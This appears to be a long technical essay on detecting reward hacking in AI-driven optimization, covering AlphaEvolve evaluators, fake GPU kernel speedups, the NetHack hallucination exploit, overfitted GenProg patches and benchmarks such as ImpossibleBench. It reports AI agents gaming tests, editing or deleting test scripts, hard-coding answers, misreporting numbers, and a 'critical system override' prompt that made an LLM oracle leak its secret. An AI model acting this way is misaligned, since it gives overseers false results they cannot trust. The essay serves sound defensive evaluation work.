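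Parts of the true curve bulge upwards, and a straight line between two points on such a stretch runs below the curve. AlphaEvolve spaced its graphs so that the lines cut off as much area as possible, and it scored better than the theoretical optimum. By a known rule, adding edges never lowers the minimum triangle density, and raises it by at most three times the increase in edge density. The team replaced the straight lines with the highest curve that this rule allowed between the points, and the search converged on the correct answer.

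The team noticed the mistake because Razborov had already solved the problem. If the problem had been open, the result would have looked like a new record. It is therefore worth testing a new evaluator first on a related problem with a proven optimum, since any score better than that optimum reveals a gap in the evaluator.

### The moving sofa

The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide. AlphaEvolve generated a path as a list of positions and rotations. The evaluator started with a shape that filled the corridor and removed every part that would leave the corridor along that path. The remaining shape was the sofa, and its area was the score.

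If the evaluator checked the shape only at each listed position, a path with large jumps between positions could carry part of the sofa straight through the inner corner. Tao says that the team prevented this with a conservative score, which counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor at all times. The reported area can therefore be too small but never too large. The reasoning resembles the slope bound. If no part of the sofa moves more than a small distance between two listed positions, then any part further than that from the walls at both positions cannot have crossed a wall in between.

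With this score, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the area of Gerver's sofa, which is 2.2195 and which Jineon Baek recently proved to be optimal. When the sofa had to turn both left and right, AlphaEvolve came within 1.5% of the best known shape. It also found a new sofa for a three-dimensional corridor with two turns in different planes. Georgiev and colleagues estimate the volume of this sofa at 1.84 and the volumes of two earlier candidates at 1.7391 and 1.7699. Conservative scoring gives a rigorous lower bound of 1.81 for the new sofa, which is about 0.03 below its estimated volume but still above the estimates for both earlier candidates.

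With a conservative score, the task-setter can also give the search more freedom. In several problems the team let AlphaEvolve choose how finely to divide a function for numerical integration. Normally the search could exploit that choice by picking a misleadingly coarse division. Tao reports that it worked well as long as the score accounted for the worst error the division could cause.

### Keeping candidates away from the scoring

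Besides exploiting gaps in the evaluator's rules, a candidate that is a program can interfere with the evaluator itself, for instance by reading stored answers or changing the function that computes its score. Every system that runs model-written code to score it is exposed to this, including FunSearch and its successor, AlphaEvolve. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, which leaves more room for code that does something other than the task.

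Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, part of the documentation for AlphaEvolve, recommends keeping the scoring logic in a separate file that the language model cannot see, and comparing the code before and after editing to confirm that nothing outside the editable block has changed. It also recommends that the evaluator parse each program and reject any that use certain Python features, such as access to the operating system or commands that run text as code. The evaluator should run each program twice on the same input to catch results that depend on chance, and flag any program that finishes in microseconds as suspicious, since it has probably stored the answer.

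These checks take little effort and are worth having, but a list of forbidden features blocks only the exploits that someone anticipated. For mathematical constructions, scoring can be separated more fully from the program being evaluated. The output is usually a list of numbers, which a fresh process can score without running the program that produced it. Then nothing the program did to its own environment can affect the score.

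An optimizer can exploit a mistake in the scoring logic even when that logic is hidden from it. In the triangle experiment, the team told AlphaEvolve only that it had to produce 100 lists of numbers, not what problem it was working on. Guided only by the scores, it still found the gap between the straight lines and the curve.

An evaluator is especially easy to exploit when it contains a language model that candidates can question. In one of the team's experiments, programs earned points for identifying hidden mathematical functions and could pay to ask simple questions of an "oracle", a language model that knew the function. Scoring a single program took hundreds of calls, so the team used a very cheap model. They had told it never to reveal the function, but when a program phrased its question in a certain way, the model sometimes began its reply by restating the formula. The best programs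 became those that extracted the formula fastest. The team then limited the oracle to "yes" or "no" and treated any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, although the model still got many answers wrong.

In a second experiment, language models played guards in a logic puzzle, with rules about when each must lie. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy worth $110 per game, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood the convoluted questions. In the comments under Tao's post, readers quote a version that did earn the full $110. It told the guard that a "critical system override" now required it to tell the truth. Google advises computing scores with ordinary deterministic code instead of a language model, which would rule out both exploits.

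### Checks in tiers

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* divides an evaluator into three tiers. Validation checks whether the code runs and whether it is safe and permissible to run. Verification checks whether it gives correct answers and respects the constraints. Evaluation measures how good the solution is. A program that fails validation gets a score such as −10,000, and the search ignores it from then on. The guide also advises recording why each program failed. AlphaEvolve does not use these records, but a person can use them to see which gaps in the evaluator the search has been probing.

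Scoring in the verification tier has to guide the search without rewarding invalid solutions, and these aims conflict. An all-or-nothing test doesn't show which failed programs are closer to passing, so Google Cloud recommends partial credit. A program that passes four tests out of five should get 0.8, and the penalty for breaking a constraint should grow with the program's distance from satisfying it. Georgiev and colleagues also found that smooth scores often worked better. But partial credit means that an invalid solution can have a high score. One risk Google lists is that a search will favor solutions that break a constraint because the gain elsewhere exceeds the penalty. It suggests raising the penalty substantially and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that such solutions are invalid. That instruction may influence what the language model proposes, but it doesn't lower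 the score of any invalid solution the model still produces.

A calculation can show how large the penalty must be. In one of the 67 problems, the task was to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to N so that the product of any two, plus one, is divisible by a square larger than 1. The score was the fraction of numbers chosen, minus one for every pair that broke the rule. The fraction can't exceed 1, so a single bad pair brings the score to zero or below. Any positive score therefore belongs to a valid set, while nearly valid sets still score higher than sets with many bad pairs, which helps guide the search. Where no such calculation is possible, it is safest to give partial credit during the search and enforce every constraint strictly before accepting a result.

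### What a strict evaluator costs

Tao says that designing a verifier that can't be exploited takes "a non-trivial amount of human effort". But setting up a problem took only up to a few hours on average, partly because the team could adapt one verifier to similar problems. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while the team got comparable ones in a day or two. The three-dimensional sofa needed more care because standard geometry software was too slow and accumulated errors that were hard to control. The team had to represent the sofa as a cloud of points and track which parts stayed inside.

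Strict scoring is also slower. The function g(x) = 1.01 − sin²(1000πx) is valid because it is never less than 0.01. The slope test rejects it, since its value at the original test points is 1.01, below the required 1.57. To accept g, the test needs points so close together that the function can fall by no more than 0.01 between them, which takes about 157,000 points instead of 1,000. Interval arithmetic happens to accept g immediately, since 1.01 minus something between 0 and 1 is always positive, but it rejects some other valid functions.

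For one problem, the team compared a fast but exploitable verifier that used floating-point numbers with a slower one that used exact fractions. A common compromise is to search with a fast verifier and recheck the winners with a slower, more accurate one. The team did this for a problem about polynomials, verifying the final results on a finer grid. This works as long as the fast verifier is only slightly wrong. If it has a serious flaw, the search may spend its whole run on exploits that the recheck will reject. Rechecking each new record during the run would reveal this early and add little time, because records are rare.

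Some strict rules exclude whole families of valid solutions. No equilateral triangle in the plane has corners whose coordinates are all fractions, so a verifier that accepts only fractions would reject every equilateral triangle. The team ran into this problem when looking for arrangements of points and lines with as many points on lines as possible. They couldn't use floating-point numbers to check whether a point is exactly on a line, so they allowed only whole-number points and lines with fractional slopes and intercepts, which they acknowledge rules out some arrangements.

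A strict evaluator can therefore make a disappointing score hard to interpret, because the search, the rules or the researchers' expectations may be at fault. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, the team thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants made a certain inequality true. They asked AlphaEvolve to find polynomials that ruled out all the other pairs, but it could not rule out a few near the edge. The evaluator was correct, but the team's expectation was wrong because they had overlooked a consequence of one of the problem's conditions. Another mathematician later proved the corrected inequalities.

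Even so, while a search is running, an evaluator that is too strict is usually better than one that is too lenient. When it wrongly rejects a valid candidate, the search loses one candidate and may still find something similar by another route, whereas an exploit that it wrongly accepts becomes a parent, and the next generation consists of variations on it.

Exact scoring cannot help if the score is only a proxy for the real goal. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues wanted to construct sets of numbers with few distinct sums and products modulo a prime p, using a construction that would stay good as p grew without limit. For primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve did slightly better than the standard benchmark. The scores were correct, but after analysing the construction, the researchers concluded that the advantage came from the limited size of the examples and would become negligible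 for very large primes.

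## First checks on a surprisingly high score

Even with a careful evaluator, a search sometimes returns a score that nobody thought possible. Two such scores, one from quantum optics and one from a video game, looked equally suspicious at first, but one was a discovery and the other was an exploit.

In March 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn set a program to design experiments that entangle photons, so that measurements on them give linked results. Dharna and colleagues reproduce Krenn's account. The program contained a model of how each optical element transforms light. It assembled set-ups at random, computed the quantum state each would produce, and kept useful set-ups as building blocks for later ones. Krenn allowed it two crystals that emit photon pairs. Each pair could be entangled in three dimensions, which Krenn compares to both photons being red, both green or both blue. Two such pairs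 have 3 × 3 = 9 joint states, so Krenn assumed that nine dimensions was the absolute limit. A week later the program had found a set-up that produced ten. According to *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020), the search ran for roughly 50,000 hours of processor time and found 21 kinds of entanglement, of which only this one exceeded nine dimensions.

*Motif* (2023) trained agents to play the game NetHack using a mixture of the game's own reward and a bonus derived from a language model's judgments of which events look like progress. The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. Motif's agent succeeded about 30% of the time according to the 2023 version of the paper, and 40% according to Dharna and colleagues.

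### Tracing how the score was earned

Krenn and his doctoral adviser, Anton Zeilinger, spent several days working out where the tenth dimension came from. Krenn had expected each crystal to emit one pair. In the program's design, either the first crystal produced all the photons or the second did, in a quantum superposition. The design also routed the light so that the photons appeared to have passed through both crystals. The crystal they came from was therefore an additional property that could be entangled. Leonard Mandel's group had used a similar technique in the early 1990s, but Krenn had never heard of it, and nobody had applied it to entanglement of this kind.

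The Motif researchers watched their agent play and saw that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations. It killed the mold, ate it, and then stayed close to another monster without attacking. A hallucinating player sees monsters change their appearance, and eventually this one looked like the Oracle. The software only checked whether a neighbouring character looked like the Oracle, so it recorded a success.

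Both results depended on someone being wrong: Krenn about what two crystals can do, and the designers of the Oracle task about what their check detected. The traces, unlike the scores, showed which kind of mistake had occurred. Every step in the optical design was ordinary physics that the simulator was supposed to represent. In NetHack, the last step before the reward was a change in what the screen displayed, and the agent was still levels away from the Oracle.

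A good trace also leads to testable predictions. Once Krenn's group understood the mechanism, they could generalize it to many other cases by hand, and laboratories later observed some effects predicted by the theory that grew out of it. The Motif trace suggested a different test: count a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. The agent trained on this modified task still succeeded, though less often. When the researchers changed only the wording of the language model's prompt, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the Oracle. Almost the same method therefore produced both an exploit and a genuine solution, which is why each output needs its own trace.

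In a long search, it makes sense to start where the score jumped. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) found that after an agent exploited the evaluator in one attempt, its later attempts tended to inherit the exploit. Many high-scoring versions may therefore share one exploit, and the first is usually the easiest to understand because it can be compared with the version just before it.

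The trace should follow what the program did, because the model's own description of it may be wrong. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming transcripts that an automated grader had marked as cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model's explanations sounded so honest that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the model had reported using numbers slightly different from those in its code, and that the difference mattered.

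### Limits that no honest solution can beat

Krenn's limit of nine was only an expectation, but some limits follow from physics or mathematics. Checking a score against such a limit takes minutes and can be done before reading any code. GPU code optimization is a good field for learning this check.

A GPU is a chip that performs many calculations at once, and a kernel is a small program that runs on it. Researchers ask language models to write faster kernels, and usually report the speedup, which is the running time of a reference version divided by that of the new kernel. The reference normally comes from PyTorch, a standard library for machine learning. A kernel must fetch its input from memory and do its arithmetic, and the chip has a maximum rate for each. Since the two can overlap, the running time T obeys

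T ≥ max(bytes moved / memory bandwidth, operations / peak arithmetic rate).

NVIDIA's H100 chip can read about 3.35 terabytes per second from its main memory, so a kernel that adds up 2 gigabytes of numbers needs at least 0.6 milliseconds to read them. If the reported time is 0.02 milliseconds, the kernel can have read at most 67 megabytes from main memory, about 3% of its input, and the on-chip cache is far too small to hold the rest. Either the kernel did not read all of its input or the timer did not cover all of its work.

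For other tasks, arithmetic is the bottleneck. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks, gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in a 16-bit number format. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but the 137 billion operations take at least 0.138 milliseconds, so the longer time is the limit. The lab adds that even a kernel that just reaches this limit deserves a closer look, because the calculation assumes perfect use of the hardware.

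A score beyond the calculated limit is not proof of an exploit, since whoever calculated the limit may have assumed more work than the task requires. One KernelBench task multiplies matrices, takes the maximum of each row, subtracts the row's mean, and applies a function that turns zero into zero. After the maximum, each row holds a single number, which is its own mean, so the subtraction always gives zero. A kernel that ignores its input and writes zeros is therefore correct for every input, and it runs far faster than any limit based on the multiplication would allow. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* concedes that one could call this a valid optimization. It is an exploit only because the task's owner wanted a fast matrix multiplication. A kernel that computes in 16 bits can also legitimately beat a limit calculated for 32, so the paper uses the 16-bit limit and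 flags only kernels more than 10% faster than it.

Staying within the limit is much weaker evidence of a genuine speedup than breaking it is of an exploit. If the reference takes 10 milliseconds and the limit is 0.6 milliseconds, a kernel that skips half the work and finishes in 5 milliseconds looks like a respectable twofold speedup. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, the limit caught few exploits because most were not fast enough to break it. The researchers also had a language model review the code, and they filtered out kernels that only called PyTorch's existing routines. Together, these checks reduced one GPT-5.2 agent's average speedup over 59 tasks from 5.34x to 2.85x.

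### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system translated PyTorch code into kernels for NVIDIA GPUs, improved them by evolutionary search, and kept an archive of good kernels to reuse on new tasks. The announcement, as quoted in Import AI (2025), claimed speedups "as high as 10—100x". In its paper, Sakana AI reported improvements on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x and a few of 50x or more.

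The extreme results needed checking first, though a 50-fold speedup can be genuine. One of Sakana's examples was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which only requires scaling each row of the other matrix. If the reference implementation performs a full matrix multiplication, it does thousands of times more arithmetic than necessary on a large matrix, so a legitimate kernel can easily be much faster.

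Some of the other results were not genuine. According to Import AI, a Twitter user examined the published kernels and found that the system had got around the evaluation. Sakana confirmed this in a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The system had sometimes bypassed the correctness check by exploiting a flaw in how the evaluation code used memory, and it had also found exploits in the tasks. The company apologized, repaired its evaluation code and promised a revised paper.

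Scaling Intelligence Lab describes one such memory exploit. The evaluator runs the reference, which leaves the correct answer in the GPU's memory. That memory is then freed, and the new kernel receives the same region for its own output. If the kernel does nothing, the evaluator reads the old answer and marks it correct.

In September 2025, Sakana published a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which reran an optimizer on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x. Leaving out the tasks with exploitable flaws reduced the average to 1.49x. Some kernels that passed KernelBench's checks had fake speedups of between 50x and 120x. These results suggest that Sakana's system could write somewhat faster kernels, but nowhere near a hundred times faster.

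### What kernel benchmarks have changed

Several of the flaws were in the tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, filtered out 43 KernelBench tasks for poor quality. Some had outputs so close to zero that a wrong answer fell within the permitted error, and others gave almost the same output whatever the random input. In KernelBench version 0.1, Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired most of the faulty tasks and offered a wider range of random inputs. It also enlarged the tasks that had taken only microseconds, because launching such a short kernel can take much longer than the computation itself. Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark that tests each kernel under several initial settings and input configurations.

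NVIDIA went further and changed the score. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, calculate the hardware limit T₀ for each of 235 tasks and compare a kernel's time T with it and with the time B of a well-optimized baseline:

score = (B − T₀) / ((T − T₀) + (B − T₀)).

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5 and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores about 0.67. No valid time can score above 1, so a single fake thousandfold speedup can't dominate the average, as it can when kernels are scored by speedup alone. If a kernel runs faster than the limit, the benchmark flags both the kernel and the limit for an audit.

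Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their own agents' submissions for reward hacking. Some kernels stored the answer they computed during the correctness check and returned it during timed runs. Others did their work on a separate queue that the timer did not measure, or replaced the timer's code. Still others returned a placeholder that did its calculation only when the evaluator compared it with the right answer, after timing had finished. The evaluator now copies the inputs to new memory addresses before each timed run, rejects placeholders, and checks whether the timing functions have been altered. It also bans extra queues, which rules out some legitimate designs.

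Every new project needs these defences because agents keep finding the same tricks. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports that early runs on one kernel showed speedups above 1,000x. After the first iteration, the kernel could return stored outputs and still pass the correctness checks.

A weak reference can also inflate a score without any exploit. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) compared models' kernels with a PyTorch reference that used the chip's faster TF32 arithmetic, as a competent engineer normally would. Against this reference, the best model's overall speedup dropped from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its kernels were slower overall than PyTorch's. Anyone who gets a surprising speedup should time the best existing alternative on the same machine before looking for more exotic explanations.

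### Why one good check is not enough

Suppose a search returns 105 high-scoring outputs, of which 5 are discoveries and 100 are exploits. Even a good check, one that passes 99% of discoveries and only 5% of exploits, would pass about 5 of each, so about half of the outputs that pass would be exploits.

| Checks applied | Discoveries left | Exploits left | Share that are discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
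| None | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| One check | 4.95 | 5 | 50% |
| Two independent checks | 4.90 | 0.25 | 95% |
| Two checks, where the second passes half the remaining exploits | 4.90 | 2.5 | 66% |
| Two checks with the same blind spot | 4.95 | 5 | 50% |

The calculation is easier to reuse when written as odds. The odds of a discovery start at 5 to 100, or 1 to 20. Passing the check multiplies them by 0.99 / 0.05, or about 20, which makes them roughly even. Passing a second check with the same accuracy multiplies them by about 20 again, provided its errors are independent of the first check's. If the second check is wrong about the same outputs as the first, passing it leaves the odds unchanged.

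Two checks can easily share a blind spot by accident. Running the Motif agent in another thousand dungeons would have measured its success rate more precisely without exposing the hallucinations, because the same software would have accepted them again. Repeating a kernel's correctness test doesn't help if the memory the kernel returns still holds the right answer. A hardware limit has different weaknesses from a correctness test, since it depends on the chip's specifications and not on the output. Reading the code has different weaknesses from both. In practice, two checks are rarely fully independent, so a second check may achieve something closer to the table's 66% than its 95%.

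The figures also depend on each exploit being checked only once. If the search can use the result to try again, a check that passes 5% of exploits offers little protection. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one exploit gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. At least one check should therefore stay outside the search, like a held-out test.

### How often current models exploit

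The starting odds that a high score comes from an exploit matter as much as the checks, and they depend partly on how often the model behind the search exploits its tasks. Published rates vary widely. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported for TechRadar in December 2026 that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The report appears to use figures from Gray Swan, an AI security company that had launched a public tracker that week. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, in which each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments and each variant runs five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж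 конкуренти* (2026) adds rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7.

Other tests of the same models give different numbers. peralice describes a benchmark of tempting shortcuts on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Among 13 older models on the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the 13.9% mentioned earlier for R1-Zero.

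The tests disagree partly because they count different things. Gray Swan includes an agent that freed up disk space by deleting a file another team was still using, which broke a constraint but didn't trick a scorer. The tests also differ in how many of their tasks can be exploited, and a model with a strong tendency to exploit will still look honest on a task that has no gap. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 agent tasks and found that frontier models could exploit 323 of them, or 16%, given only the task description.

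Even when exploits are uncommon, they can account for most high scores, because discoveries are rare. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 yields a discovery, and every exploit scores highly. At Astra's exploit rate, there are 8 exploits for each discovery. After one check as good as the one in the table, 71% of the results that pass are discoveries, and after a second independent check, 98% are. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, there are 628 exploits for each discovery, and discoveries make up only 3% of the results that pass the first check and 38% of those that pass both.

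Rates measured in tests may also understate how often models cheat in other work. In one tentative experiment, peralice added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on that task fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed. Measuring the rate on the task at hand is safer, by picking high-scoring outputs at random and tracing each one fully. A small sample will quickly reveal a serious problem but can't rule one out. If 20 traced outputs contain no exploits, the true share among the high scorers could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

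## Testing programs on cases the search has not seen

Working out how a program got its score can take an expert hours, but anyone can run the program on new inputs in seconds. In 2015, researchers in automated program repair found that this can reveal a lot about results that had looked excellent.

### Patches that passed their tests

GenProg uses evolutionary search to find bug fixes. The user gives it a buggy program and a suite of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. GenProg deletes code or inserts copies of code from elsewhere in the program, scores each patched version by the tests it passes, and stops when one passes them all. In 2012 its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs in C programs.

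In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the 414 patches GenProg produced. Only 110 gave the right outputs on the tests GenProg itself had used. Five were correct, and together they fixed two of the 105 bugs.

The other 304 patches had passed because of flaws in the scoring. Most of the test scripts for libtiff, an image library, checked only that the program exited without reporting an error. The test script for the PHP language was itself a PHP program, and the evaluator ran it with the patched copy of PHP. If the patch crashed the script, the evaluator could record a pass.

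The 110 patches that actually passed are more instructive, because a well-isolated evaluator would have accepted them too. Of these, 104 amounted to deleting some of the program's functionality. Typically, one test triggered a bug in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made that test pass without making any others fail. One libtiff bug was a faulty check for integer overflow. GenProg's patches removed the check, which reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine.

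Qi and colleagues built Kali, a much simpler tool that can only remove functionality, to see how much the evolutionary search had contributed. Kali found test-passing patches for 27 of the bugs and correct patches for three, while GenProg found test-passing patches for 18 and correct patches for two.

They also reran GenProg with repaired scoring and new tests that exposed each bad patch. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those, it produced none. One likely reason is that better tests can remove exploits but can't add correct patches to the search space, and GenProg's contained few. A later system could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could express only three of those patches.

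Even when a correct patch exists, many wrong ones may also pass the tests. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces*, Long and Rinard examined two later repair systems and typically found at most one correct patch per bug, but orders of magnitude more wrong patches that passed every test. The problem also occurs outside C. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) analysed 84 patches that passed their tests and judged 11 correct and 61 incorrect.

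Researchers call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data but predicts new data badly. Smith, Barr and colleagues measured it with held-out tests in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They collected 998 buggy programs that first-year students had submitted for six small assignments, such as finding the median of three numbers. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers built the other, mostly with a tool called KLEE, so that its inputs exercised every branch of a correct reference solution.

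When GenProg used the instructor's suite, its median patch passed all of those tests and 75% of the held-out ones. Its patches did worse when it used only part of that suite. If a program already passed most of its tests, repair was about as likely to break it further as to improve it. These programs were only about 20 lines long, so the exact figures may not apply to large software. The students also overfitted, and the repair tools did no worse. The students saw only how many of the instructor's tests they passed, not the tests themselves, so a pass count alone was enough for people to overfit.

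### How many held-out tests are enough

Suppose a program is wrong on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and a tester draws n inputs at random from the same source. The program gets each one right with probability 1 − p, so it passes all of them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A program that is wrong on 2% of inputs passes 100 random tests with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. Catching it with 95% probability takes 149 tests, the smallest n for which 0.98ⁿ is below 0.05. For a small error rate p, the number needed is roughly 3/p, so an error rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests and one in a million takes about three million.

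The formula also gives an upper limit on a program's error rate. If the program passes all n random tests, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. For small n, the exact formula is more accurate. Ten passes rule out only error rates above 26%. SpecBench averages 93 held-out tests per task, and 93 passes rule out rates above 3.2%.

Held-out tests, like any other check, lose this power once they are used to help choose the program. Of 1,000 programs that are each wrong on 2% of inputs, about 49 would pass all 149 tests.

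### Inputs that random tests miss

A program that memorizes the visible tests is easy to catch. One of SpecBench's tasks is to write a C compiler. Zhao and colleagues found that the coding agent Codex had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input and returned the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, so a single held-out test would probably have exposed it. The same search had earlier produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

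Random tests are much less likely to expose a program that fails on very few inputs. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of 32-bit numbers, so if a function adds every pair correctly except one, a billion random tests would have about a one in 18 billion chance of hitting the bad pair.

An error rate also doesn't measure how much harm each error does. Without its overflow check, libtiff should handle ordinary images as before. A test on random photographs would put p close to zero, even though an attacker would deliberately send an image that causes an overflow.

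Testers therefore need to choose some inputs deliberately. The instructor in the student study divided the possible inputs into groups that a program should treat alike, and took one from each. KLEE analyzes the code and solves for inputs that reach each branch. Smith and colleagues ran it on the reference solution, but a tester who suspects special-casing could run it on the candidate, since a special case is a branch in the candidate's code. The solver would fail to find inputs for a branch that depends on a cryptographic hash of the input, though such a branch would look odd to anyone reading the code. An easier method is to record which lines of the candidate run during the held-out tests. A person can then read the lines that never ran and ask why they are there.

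### Recognizing a wrong answer

Generating a million inputs is easy, but someone has to know what the program should return for each. Property-based testing avoids this by checking a condition that every correct output must satisfy. However, incorrect outputs can also satisfy a poorly chosen condition. *EvilGenie* describes an early case in which GenProg had to produce a sorted list, and the test checked only that the output was in order. GenProg passed by returning an empty list, which is always in order.

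Checking a second property, that the output contains the same items as the input, including repeats, closes this gap. Given the list 3, 1, 3, a program that returns 1, 3 has put its output in order and kept every distinct value, but it has lost an item. For numbers, only one output satisfies both properties, so together they define sorting completely. Few real programs can be defined this way, and testers usually have to rely on properties that a wrong output can also satisfy, such as not crashing. These checks still help. *Astor* (2018) reports that a tool called Opad, which ran patched programs on large numbers of generated inputs and added two such general checks, caught 321 of 427 overfitted patches from GenProg and similar systems but missed the other quarter.

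In differential testing, the tester runs the candidate and a trusted program on the same inputs and investigates every disagreement. This works well when the search is looking for a faster version of an existing program, as with GPU kernels. It works less well for bug repair, because comparing a patched program with the original can reveal whether the patch changed behaviour that was already correct, but not whether it fixed the bug.

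Comparison with a reference can also reveal that a test suite lacks a whole category of tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler that passed the GCC torture suite, a set of more than 900 programs that developers use to check production compilers. Zhao and colleagues ran it on SpecBench's held-out tests, which include 61 invalid programs that GCC, the standard open-source compiler, rejects. The new compiler handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined several features, but it silently accepted many of the invalid ones, such as a program that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The torture suite contains only valid programs, so adding more of them would not have exposed this problem.

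When the two programs give different outputs, a person still has to interpret the difference, because the reference can be wrong and some languages leave certain behaviour up to the compiler. Comparing the programs won't reveal a mistake that both contain.

A tester can write the requirement as a formal specification, in mathematics, and prove that the program meets it for every input, including the one pair in 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Qi and colleagues describe repair systems that use such specifications to produce patches with a guarantee of correctness, but the specifications are rare. In March 2014, Smith and colleagues found that only 43 of 4,685 Python-related packages in the Debian operating system depended on the most popular Python library for writing formal specifications. The proof also covers only what is in the specification. For example, one could prove that the program returning an empty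 list satisfies the formal specification "The output is in order."

### Comparing ways to detect exploits

*EvilGenie* compares held-out tests with other ways of detecting exploits by today's coding agents, using 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. Each agent works in a folder that contains the visible tests and the script that runs them, and it can edit both. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They also flagged any change to the test files and asked a language model to judge each solution, then reviewed the flagged cases by hand.

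Across three commercial agents, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were clear exploits, such as hard-coded answers, and three were heuristics that worked only on some kinds of input. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case. A failed held-out test was therefore a good reason to inspect the code, but not enough to call the solution an exploit.

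The held-out tests also missed some bad solutions. In three cases, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 wrote a heuristic that passed every visible and held-out test without solving the general problem. Such a heuristic might solve small inputs by brute force and return 0 for every large one, because 0 is usually right. The tests for the problem were badly distributed, and the held-out ones came from the same pool as the visible ones, so drawing more tests from that pool would not have helped much.

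Watching the test files was less informative. Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test script several times, but only after its solution had passed, and the solutions were correct. The model judge did best on the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, where GPT-5 as the judge raised one false alarm and missed no known exploit. It may have missed others, because the researchers only spot-checked the solutions that nothing had flagged. The comparison also rests on only 12 confirmed cases of exploits and heuristics.

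The other nine problems had faulty tests, which either rejected some valid answers or contradicted the task. Codex hard-coded answers in four of these nine cases, compared with one in 145 on the rest. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the large difference suggests that agents are far more likely to exploit tests they can't pass honestly.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench and 349 from SWE-bench, which uses real bugs from open-source projects, and altered the tests to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, a test expects a wrong value, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results for the same input. The agents were told to follow the description and to stop if a test was flawed. Any program that passes has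 therefore exploited the tests, so nobody has to judge its code to identify the exploit.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench ones. Some agents edited the tests, and others changed the program so that no test could fail. When a value had to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrote a new kind of object that counted as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted how many times the test had called it and gave a different answer the second time.

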